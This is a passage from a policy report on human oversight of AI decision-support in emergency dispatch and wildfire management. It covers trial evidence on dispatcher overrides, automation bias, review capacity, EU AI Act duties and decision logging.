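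If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, the 90th percentile is 20 + 1.28 × 5 = 26.4, so the service needs 27 units. If a hotter climate raises the mean to 24 and the standard deviation to 7.5, the 90th percentile becomes 24 + 1.28 × 7.5 = 33.6, and the service needs 34. A planner who updated only the mean would provide only 31 units.

The budget, however, may still pay for 27:

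| | Old demand, 27 units | New demand, 27 units | New demand, 34 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a shortage | 8% | 34% | 9% |
| Average shortfall per day | 0.2 units | 1.7 units | 0.3 units |
| Daily cost (idle unit = 1) | 8.8 | 20.3 | 13.2 |

With 27 units, the probability of having enough falls to 65.5%. That would be the right level only if a missing ambulance cost 0.655/0.345, or 1.9 times as much as an idle one. The ratio fell from nine to 1.9 because demand changed while the number of units stayed at 27, not because anyone at the service or the budget office decided to lower it. The city may have better uses for the money than seven more ambulances, but it can't weigh them unless someone shows it the new ratio.

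### Falling back to a simple rule

Sometimes a service should stop using the model and use a simple rule instead. Sending crews to the closest fires needs no weather records, so a change in climate cannot make the rule's data out of date. But a rule that closes a road when a river forecast passes a fixed level still depends on the forecast, and a rule that flags a day as dangerous if it is as hot as the hottest 5% of past days will flag more days each decade.

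A service should sometimes switch from the model to a simple rule even when the model is probably still working. Suppose the model normally saves 100 acres a day but only 20 if conditions have moved outside its data, while the rule saves 80 either way. If *p* is the chance that conditions have moved, the model saves 100 − 80*p* acres a day on average, so the service should switch when *p* is above 25%. This threshold is lower when the model's normal advantage over the rule is smaller.

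Jiang and Sun suggest a milder fallback for PyroAdapt. If the archive holds too few similar days, the agency would use the original pretrained model without the retrieval step. They have not tested this, and they advise setting the rule before measuring its effect, since anyone who chooses the cut-off afterwards can pick one that makes the system look better.

For a fire agency, the written rule might be to assign crews to the closest fires whenever the day's distance from the training data passes the cut-off, or whenever the model's ranges for two fires overlap too much to separate them. The rule also needs a condition for switching back, such as seven consecutive days inside the cut-off, or the agency could change systems every morning during a heatwave. Dispatchers should practise the simple rule on ordinary days so that they are ready to use it in an extreme event.

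## How often people correct these systems, and how well

A written fallback rule covers only the failures that an agency foresaw. For the rest, services rely on a person to notice that the advice is wrong and override it. Lawmakers who require human oversight assume that people can do this. The best evidence on whether they can comes from ambulance dispatch, because researchers have run randomised trials there.

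### The Copenhagen trial

A dispatcher who realises that a patient's heart has stopped can tell the caller how to start CPR. Researchers in Copenhagen built software that analyses emergency calls and estimates, second by second, the chance of a cardiac arrest. On 108,607 recorded calls, it recognised 84.1% of the arrests, while the dispatchers who took those calls had recognised 72.5%, according to *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls*. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

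Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether the software helped dispatchers on live calls. It processed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Each time it suspected an arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who heeded it had to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. The team then used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to find out which of the suspected arrests were real:

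| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |

Chance could explain all of these differences. Yet the software recognised more of the arrests than the dispatchers did, 85.0% against 77.5% across all the calls it processed. In the group that saw alerts, it flagged arrests about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised them.

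The trial had little room to find a benefit. It counted only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points even if they had followed every alert. The team had planned its sample around a difference of 10 points. The observed rise of 2.6 points is compatible with anything from a fall of about two points to a rise of about seven. Taken at face value, it means dispatchers in the alert group missed 22 arrests instead of about 30. The same dispatchers worked in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts they saw, which would shrink the measured difference.

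### Why ignoring an alert is usually right

Suppose 1% of calls are cardiac arrests, and the software catches 85% of them and raises a false alarm on 3% of the other calls. In 10,000 calls:

| | Arrest | No arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 85 | 297 | 382 |
| No alert | 15 | 9,603 | 9,618 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 382 alerts, 85 (22%) are real. A dispatcher who ignored every alert would be right 78% of the time, but some patients in the other 22% of cases could die as a result. In Copenhagen, where 0.7% of calls were for cardiac arrests, 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of dispatchers' own suspicions.

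These percentages include alerts on calls where the dispatcher already suspected an arrest. An alert can change the response only when the dispatcher disagrees with it. Across both groups in the trial, dispatchers failed to recognise 54 arrests that the software had flagged. They also sent less than a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 calls that it had wrongly flagged. So when dispatchers and the software disagreed, the software was right in roughly 54 of 1,573 cases, or 3.4%.

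Following the software could still have been the better policy, and we can use the trigger formula for flood payouts to work out when. Suppose that recognising an arrest raises the patient's chance of survival by two percentage points. At $14.2 million a life, each recognition is worth $284,000, and each disputed alert is worth 3.4% of that, or about $9,700. Sending a full response to every disputed alert would therefore be worthwhile if each response cost less than $9,700, including any harm to patients who wait longer as a result.

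Following every alert would probably do less harm on an ordinary day than in a heatwave, since Blomberg and colleagues calculated that it would have raised the number of ambulances sent by only 2.7%. In a heatwave with every vehicle out, one wasted trip could lead to another patient's death. Either way, a dispatcher sees about 28 wasted trips for each arrest that the software catches and she would have missed, so it isn't surprising that she learns to trust her own judgment.

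### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

Dispatchers can follow software's advice more easily when doing so doesn't require an extra ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested such advice in two Swedish regions, in a trial reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. The trial covered situations where several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became available. Software estimated each patient's risk from the call notes and, in a random half of cases, marked the highest-risk patient on the dispatcher's screen.

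Dispatchers chose the recommended patient 80.9% of the time when they saw the mark and 54.0% when they didn't. The ambulance went first to the patient with the worst vital signs on a standard scale in 68.3% of cases with the advice and 62.5% without it, compared with 55.7% for a random choice. The difference between having the advice and not having it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The team warned that changing only the random numbers it used to fill in missing vital signs could determine whether the result was significant.

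Dispatchers overrode the software's advice in about 126 of 660 cases, which made the results worse on average. Had they always followed it, the ambulance would have gone to the right patient in about 26 more cases, and the score would have been 72.2%.

Most of that loss came from rejecting the software's most reliable advice. The software marked advice red when its confidence was high and orange when it was low. Red advice was right 78.5% of the time and orange 67.4%, but dispatchers followed them almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). If they had always followed red advice and used their own judgement only on orange, the score would have been 71.8%, nearly as high as if they had always followed the software.

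The trial left out the cases where people have the clearest advantage, because dispatchers excluded any choice that depended on where the patients were or on a risk at the scene, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. The results show that dispatchers are not very good at overruling a risk score on medical grounds, but not whether their local knowledge is useful.

### Seattle's nurse line

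*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), in The Seattle Times, reports that software from the Danish company Corti monitors all of the Seattle Fire Department's medical calls. Since December 2023, when a call seems minor, a message has suggested that the dispatcher transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas, run by the city's ambulance contractor, instead of sending an ambulance. Corti's software also detected cardiac arrests in the Danish research, but the department says it uses live prompts only for minor problems.

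Dispatchers decide whether to follow a prompt, and the department says it does not penalise them for ignoring one. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% (Corti had announced 50%), which suggests that dispatchers accept many of the prompts. The department has not said how many they reject. Michael Sayre, its medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another. He said in 2025 that this had not happened, but that the system worked and the next step was to use it on more serious calls.

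Critics object mainly to the secrecy. The department used the prompts for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. A city technology officer had warned in 2019 that the software might be biased by accent, disability or race. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), the department did not address the warning before it began using AI on live calls, and experts want the department to stop using it until there is a public evaluation. Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told the city council in September that the decision "still rests with the dispatcher". Officials also said the University of Washington was evaluating the program.

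The chief's answer is true but is weak evidence of safety, because the city cannot tell how often dispatchers accept a bad prompt. When a nurse orders an ambulance, the city's time standards do not apply and the city does not track the wait. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, aged 71, waited more than ten hours after a transfer to the nurse line and died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit that the contractor settled in 2026. Her case came before the live prompts, so the software played no part in it. But if a dispatcher accepted a wrong prompt today, the city would not record the wait that followed either.

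### Weather forecasters and fire managers

Weather forecasters have adjusted the output of computer models for decades, and they find out within days whether they were right. Over two decades, forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center beat the two main American models by 20–40% at predicting an inch or more of rain in the next day, but beat the stronger European model by only 5–15%. These comparisons predate AI weather models and use the raw output of single models. Automatic corrections or averaging several models would remove some of the same errors, so the forecasters' lead over the best automatic forecast is probably smaller.

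Forecasters' own accuracy has also depended on the models. A National Weather Service note on rainfall forecasts describes a 37-year record of slow, steady improvement by forecasters and cites an argument that better models explain the trend. On this view, forecasters deserve credit only for how much they improve on the model. The note also cites an earlier study, which found that the gains depended more on the models than on forecasters' years of experience.

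Forecasters' corrections help most when they know about a recurring error in the model. Training material from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, teaches forecasters to recognise patterns that a model handles badly and to correct the affected areas. According to this material, forecasters still improve accuracy at short range. But the same corrections can make forecasts worse after a model is updated. Suppose a model always forecasts a valley 3 °C too cold, so the forecaster adds 3 °C. If the developers fix the error without telling her, her correction will make an accurate forecast 3 °C too warm.

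There seem to be no comparable figures for fire managers, few of whom have yet received a model's advice on crews. The nearest case is NMAC's decision on 12 August 2026 to pass over the Northwest, its top-ranked region. The committee may have been right to override its own ranking, but nobody knows what the crews would have achieved in the Northwest.

Fire managers' overrides are most likely to help when they draw on information the model lacks, such as which residents have no vehicles. They are less likely to help when a manager just disagrees with the model's forecast of how fast a fire will grow, although a good guess could still improve on a model that explains only 30% of the variation in growth.

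### Do people and software do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

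The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
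| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. That would explain the Swedish result, where the software was better than the dispatchers' own judgment and the dispatchers' overrides lowered the score.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 420 papers on newer, generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had also tested the AI alone. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of medical diagnosis in which clinicians scored 75% without AI and 82–85% with it. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly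 higher than the clinicians' scores with AI.

A reanalysis of the 2024 data suggests that feedback may help people work better with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers. In those papers, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and in the rest they did slightly worse (−0.17). The difference could be due to chance, and no study had deliberately varied the feedback. But it fits the evidence from forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right. Many dispatchers don't find out what happened to a patient, so the experiments without feedback may describe their work better.

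### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this loss. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 articles, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, sometimes even in incorrect advice.

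People also make the mistake of rejecting good advice. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* warns that practitioners often follow their own intuition over the AI's output at the patient's expense. The Swedish dispatchers did this with the red marks, but not because they disliked the software. They seem to have been more likely to rerun the comparison when the system hid its advice, perhaps hoping to see it.

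Reducing one fault tends to increase the other, and the better trade depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose a dispatcher wrongly rejects 5% of good advice and corrects half of the bad advice. In 1,000 decisions:

| Good advice | Good advice rejected | Bad advice corrected | Net effect of the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 49 | 10 | 39 more mistakes |
| 900 | 45 | 50 | 5 fewer mistakes |
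| 700 | 35 | 150 | 115 fewer mistakes |

The dispatcher's overrides do as much good as harm when about 91% of the advice is good. The same habits do harm when the model is excellent and a great deal of good when it is poor. A service that measured its dispatchers' overrides in a normal year might conclude that it should stop them, and so lose their protection in a year when the climate moved outside the range of the model's training data.

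### Do people do better in conditions nobody has seen?

The last row of that table supports keeping a person in charge during an extreme event, but it assumes that people still catch half of the errors. There is very little direct evidence on whether they do. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks with examples unlike its training data. None of the tasks was emergency work, and neither the Danish nor the Swedish trial compared ordinary days with extreme ones.

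There are good reasons to expect people to help correct these systems. A flood forecaster who knows that a neural network's predictions level off in extreme rain can distrust a forecast that has stopped rising, and one who knows that some AI weather models underestimate record heat can check a physics-based forecast. People can also reason from causes, so someone who sees a bridge blocked with debris can expect flooding upstream even if no such flood appears in the records.

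Extreme events are new to people as well as to models. The call centre staff working during British Columbia's heat dome had never had such a day, and they had less time than usual to question anything. Rarity can also distort judgement. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching experiment, people's answers became biased when mismatched faces were rare, and people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

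The study of 457 clinicians may be the closest guide to how well people would correct these models. It tested biased advice, and a model also tends to err in a consistent direction when conditions shift, as the flood networks did. The biased advice made the clinicians less accurate even on familiar kinds of cases. Forecasters have a better record, but it comes from ordinary and moderately bad days, and they had frequent practice with the same models.

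## Setting up an override that operators can use

Weather forecasters correct their models well partly because they have hours to study a map, see the observations themselves and can issue whatever forecast they choose. A dispatcher may have none of these advantages, even if the rulebook lets her override the software. Her authority is real only if she has enough time, information the model lacks, a workable alternative and the formal power to choose it, and won't be punished for reasonably rejecting the software's recommendation.

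### How operators lose real authority

Lack of time is often the first obstacle to using an override. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Control rooms can also leave their staff with no information beyond what the software uses. If the coordinator and the software both work from the same weather feed, fire map and crew list, she can add only a hunch. Someone else usually has the useful facts, such as a deputy who knows that a bridge is closed. The service needs a way to get those facts to the coordinator before the proposal takes effect.

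If the screen shows only one proposal and a reject button, rejecting the proposal leaves the fire without a crew while the coordinator works out another plan by hand. Showing the next two options as well, with the predicted result of each, would prevent this delay on most days. It would not help at Preparedness Level 5, when every alternative means taking a crew from another fire.

Kerr County's dispatcher had no formal power to send an alert without a supervisor. Staff can also lose power when software acts first, because they can then only try to reverse its decision. *Computer Says No!* (Elyounes, 2021) describes a fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency that could decide by itself to cut a person's benefits.

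Blame is harder to see. Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a probability *q* that her own choice is better than the software's. If she follows the software and it is wrong, she pays a personal cost *c*. If she overrides it and she is wrong, she pays *b*. To protect herself, she should override only when

q > b / (b + c)

If a wrong override and a wrong acceptance are equally unpleasant for a dispatcher, she overrides whenever she thinks she is more likely to be right than the advice. If the inquiry after a wrong override is nine times as unpleasant as the questions after a wrong acceptance, she has to be more than 90% sure before she overrides. Seattle's fire department states in writing that it does not penalise overrides, but a service with such a policy can still produce this effect by ranking dispatchers on how often they depart from the advice.

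### Six dispatchers and 300 proposals an hour

Suppose a control room has six dispatchers, and each needs 90 seconds to check a proposal. Together they can review 6 × 3,600/90 = 240 an hour if they do nothing else. Queues form well before that limit. If proposals arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, Erlang's methods give these average waits:

| Proposals an hour | Share of dispatchers' time | Average wait before review |
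|---|---|---|
| 150 | 63% | 9 seconds |
| 200 | 83% | 53 seconds |
| 230 | 96% | 5 minutes |
| 300 | 125% | 15 minutes after the first hour, and rising |

No ambulance service will hold vehicles for 15 minutes, so when 300 proposals arrive each hour, dispatchers have to either cut every review to 72 seconds or approve 60 proposals an hour unread. The screen doesn't show which 60 are safe to approve unread, and approving becomes a habit. Dispatchers also answer calls, and if calls take half their time, they can review only 120 proposals an hour.

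The way out is to review fewer proposals. Suppose that 270 of the 300 are routine and the software gets 2% of them wrong. The other 30 fall outside the range of its training data, and it gets 20% of those wrong. The dispatchers have the habits assumed in the previous section, wrongly rejecting 5% of good advice and correcting half of the bad:

| Proposals | Bad advice | Corrected | Good advice rejected | Net effect of review |
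|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 routine | 5.4 | 2.7 | 13.2 | 10.5 more mistakes |
| 30 out of range | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 fewer mistakes |

Reviewing everything would make the results worse, even with enough staff. Reviewing only the 30 takes 45 of the six dispatchers' combined 360 minutes. They could spend four minutes on each and still use only a third of their time. In four minutes a dispatcher can ring the caller back or ask a crew what they can see, and will probably catch more than half of the errors.

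The service should also check routine proposals where a mistake could kill someone, and give them the longer review too, since a hurried one may do more harm than good. It should check a few of the rest at random each hour, because the 2% error rate could rise without anyone noticing.

For everything else, the service has to decide in advance what happens when no dispatcher responds. A routine proposal can go ahead. If no dispatcher reviews an out-of-range proposal within, say, three minutes, the system could fall back on a simple rule, such as sending the closest ambulance.

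If proposals rise to 450 an hour during a heatwave and half of them are out of range, the 225 reviews would take 338 of the 360 minutes available. Dispatchers who spend half their time on calls could do only 120. The service should therefore rank the flagged proposals by what is at stake, review them from the top and let the simple rule handle the rest. It has to decide this before the summer, because nobody will have time during the heatwave.

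### What European law requires, and when

Annex III of the European Union's 2024 AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls and software that dispatches emergency services or sets their priority. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely.

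The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. "Support" could include enough staff, but neither article sets a minimum time per decision or protects a dispatcher who rejects the system's advice.

These duties do not apply to dispatch software yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Dispatch software that counts as a medical device may also fall under a separate part of the Act, which starts on 2 August 2028.

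The exception for existing systems gives private operators a reason not to redesign old models. An ambulance company that redesigns one to cope with hotter summers might take on the full set of duties, which it would avoid by leaving the model alone. The regulation refers to changes in design, so retraining the same model on newer data may not count, but the company would have to judge that for itself.

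Which tools count as high-risk depends on how close they come to the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples:

| Software | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition | High-risk |
| Predicts wildfire spread and clearly recommends where staff should go | High-risk |
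| Interprets fire or flood risk in advance to help position crews, with analysts and the commander confirming | On the list but exempt |
| Models fire spread or maps flood-prone areas, with no link to dispatch | Outside the list |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Outside the list |

Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software closely matches the first example, and the optimiser that assigns hotshot crews would fall under the second if a European agency used it. Google's river forecasts would probably not be covered. The guidelines are a non-binding draft with no timetable for adoption, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026).

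The third example is the troubling one. The tool is exempt because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm its output, but Article 14, which exists to make such checks effective, doesn't apply to exempt tools. If the commander approves 300 proposals an hour without reading them, the reason for the exemption no longer holds, and the service may not find out.

Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by concentrating on AI suppliers, the law does not deal adequately with design and working context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but only the ambulance service can hire more dispatchers. The 2026 amendments also softened the training duty, so employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

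The United States has no equivalent law for dispatch software, but federal agencies have their own rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave them a year to adopt minimum safeguards for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, operator training and human oversight, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. The memorandum could cover a Forest Service tool for assigning crews, but it does not apply to a city's emergency call centre.

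### Ben Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. People are unable to do the oversight that the policies assign to them. And because the policies assume that people can do it, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty software without fixing it.

On this view, an override button falsely reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, it lets the agency and its supplier blame the operator who did not press it. Green doubts that training or explanations will solve the problem, and the trial of 457 clinicians supports him on explanations. The Seattle fire chief offered this kind of reassurance when he told his city council that the decision still rests with the dispatcher.

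He would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which, before adopting a system, would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. Few emergency services could pass such a review today, although the Danish and Swedish ambulance trials are the sort of evidence he wants.

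Copenhagen's dispatchers missed more than a fifth of cardiac arrests without a model's help, and a service that waits for proof that oversight works will keep missing them. This is a good reason to run trials quickly, but a weaker reason to skip them, since showing alerts to the dispatchers did not clearly help.

Human oversight probably suits emergency work better than it suits many government decisions, but only when overrides rest on local facts that the software lacks. A fire commander can see the smoke, while a caseworker reviewing a benefits claim reads the same file as the software.

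The most important reply is that an override that slightly worsens decisions on an average day may still be worth having if it prevents a terrible mistake in a rare disaster. Hardly anyone has tested whether people would catch such a mistake, but an agency can test its own staff cheaply, so it is reasonable to ask for that evidence before the system goes live. Green's proposal allows human oversight that passes such a test.

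### Deciding before the emergency

If people judge poorly under pressure, a service can leave them less to decide in an emergency by agreeing on a trigger months earlier, at a planning meeting where officials have time to hear objections. The trigger also protects officials from blame, because one who evacuates a town at the agreed point is following the plan rather than a hunch. And it works at night, when the person with the authority to decide is asleep.

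The planners have to allow for delays. A fire trigger is usually a line on the map, such as a ridge or a road, and its distance from the town should be at least

distance = speed of the fire × (time to issue the alert + time for people to leave)

If the alert takes 25 minutes to issue and residents need an hour to get out, the trigger line must be 1.4 miles from the first houses for a fire moving at one mile an hour, and 4.25 miles for one moving at three. If planners drew the line for the slower fire, the faster one would reach the houses 28 minutes after crossing it, three minutes after the alert. As fires get faster, a once-safe line becomes too close, so the agency has to check its triggers as often as its models.

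Triggers can fail in ways that a person would notice. A fire may start on the town's side of the trigger line, or strong winds may ground the aircraft that would have detected it crossing. A sensible compromise for evacuations is to restrict officers' discretion to delay an alert but not their discretion to issue one early. Any officer on duty may order people out before the trigger is reached, but holding back the alert after that requires a second named officer and a written reason within five minutes, or the alert goes out.

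This compromise doesn't work for crews. Residents who evacuate early lose a night's sleep, but sending a crew early to one fire takes it away from another, so neither sending the crew nor holding it back is the cautious choice. A trigger can still work for calling in off-duty staff, where the main cost is overtime.

### Los Angeles, January 2025

On 7 January 2025, fires broke out in extreme winds in Pacific Palisades, a district of Los Angeles, and near Altadena, an unincorporated community in Los Angeles County. The fires killed 31 people. That September, the county published a review of alerts and evacuations that it had commissioned from the McChrystal Group, a consultancy. The city's fire department published its own review of the Palisades fire in October.

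The Eaton fire, near Altadena, started soon after 6 p.m. The evacuation order for the west of the town went out at about 3:25 a.m., and nearly all of the 19 people the fire killed died there. The county's reviewers found outdated policies, confusion over who had authority to do what, unfilled posts and systems that did not share information. Turning a commander's decision into a public alert took 20 to 30 minutes.

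They also reported that fire staff in the field had suggested evacuating the foothills at around midnight, more than three hours before the order. If nobody records who received such a suggestion and what they did with it, a reviewer can't tell whether the commanders rejected it or never heard it, and so can't tell whether the remedy is better judgement or better radios.

The argument over the Palisades fire was about whether the fire department had called up enough crews. Forecasters had warned of the winds days earlier, but the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the department let about 1,000 firefighters go home at the end of their shift and staffed only five of more than 40 extra engines. The department's published review described its preparations as going beyond its standard plan. The newspaper later reported that an earlier draft had described the decision not to call up every available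 crew as inconsistent with department policy.

The two versions disagree about whether officials had overridden their own rule. A record made on the day would have settled that, and it would need to contain more than the decision:

| What to record | What it would show about Los Angeles |
|---|---|
| The forecast and any proposal on the screen, with the time | What officials knew when they chose the staffing |
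| The rule in force and what it called for | Whether the staffing followed policy or departed from it |
| The options, including those rejected, and their cost | Whether anyone weighed keeping the 1,000 firefighters on |
| Suggestions from the field and who received them | What became of the midnight suggestion |
| Who decided, on what authority, and the reason in a sentence | Whether confusion over authority delayed the order |
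| The times of the decision, its approval and the alert | Where the 20 to 30 minutes went |

Nobody should be able to edit an entry afterwards, but officials should be able to add dated comments. INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of the European rules, gives a minimum of six months for keeping a system's logs. The county's review came out more than eight months after the fires, and British Columbia's heat-dome review took about a year, so a service should keep its records for several years. The European rule covers what the software logs automatically, so the service has to collect the operators' reasons separately.

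Dispatchers have little time for logging. At 20 seconds an entry, recording reasons for all 300 proposals would take 100 of the 360 minutes that six dispatchers have between them in an hour, while recording reasons for only the 30 they review would take ten. The software can fill in the time, the forecast and the rule, so the dispatcher only has to choose a reason from a short menu or say it aloud.

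### Display, drills and judging overrides

For proposals that people review, the screen should show how uncertain the model's estimates are and how much the day's conditions differ from its training data. For example, a fire coordinator might see that a crew would save an estimated 400 acres at fire B, with a range of 100 to 700, and 300 at fire A, with a range of 50 to 550. She might also see that the day's dissimilarity index is well above its cut-off. The ranges overlap so much that the choice should depend on factors such as a closed road or an exhausted crew.

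Showing uncertainty won't be enough by itself, because the Swedish dispatchers followed confident and unconfident advice almost equally often. The service can tie each warning to an action. For instance, when the index passes the cut-off, the software could hide its proposal until the coordinator enters her own choice. This takes longer, so it suits the 30 proposals an hour that get a full review but not the other 270.

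Staff also need practice at catching errors, but a good model rarely makes any. Airport X-ray screeners have the same problem because real weapons are rare, so their software inserts images of fake ones and records whether the screener notices. A dispatch service could insert wrong proposals in the same way, with a safeguard that cancels each one before a vehicle moves.

The planted errors should resemble those a changing climate will cause. One drill might use a river forecast that stops rising while the rain gets heavier. Another might use a faulty humidity sensor or a staffing plan built for last decade's hottest day. Drills should also cover the fallback, including a night when the supervisor doesn't answer the phone.

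With two planted errors a week, each dispatcher would face about 100 in a year. If she caught half, the service would know her true detection rate to within about ten percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 22 points, too wide to show whether training had helped. The results would also provide the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce, if the service published them even when they were bad.

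Supervisors may misjudge dispatchers if they only count overrides. Suppose one dispatcher overrides 50 of 1,000 proposals, and her choice is better in 15 cases and worse in 35. Another overrides 200 of 1,000, and his choice is better in 120 cases and worse in 80. He overrides four times as often, but his overrides produce a net gain of 40 cases, compared with a net loss of 20 for hers.

The replay problem makes it hard to find out which choice was better. Ambulance services can compare patients' vital signs, as the Swedish researchers did, and fire agencies can use blind expert reviews. Both should pool many decisions before judging any dispatcher. A dispatcher whose overrides are right 60% of the time has a 37% chance of being right in five or fewer of her next ten.

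The service will probably learn more if it groups overrides by the logged reason than by operator. If overrides for closed roads nearly always help and overrides of the risk score usually don't, the service can make the first kind easier and ask for a second opinion on the second.

A rising override rate can still be a sign that the model has got worse. A dispatcher with the habits in the capacity example will override about 6% of proposals when 98% of the advice is good, and nearly 19% when only 70% is. Her habits are the same in both cases, so the increase comes from the worse advice. A service that capped overrides at 6% would block two-thirds of her overrides in the week the model failed, and would lose one of its earliest signs that conditions had changed.
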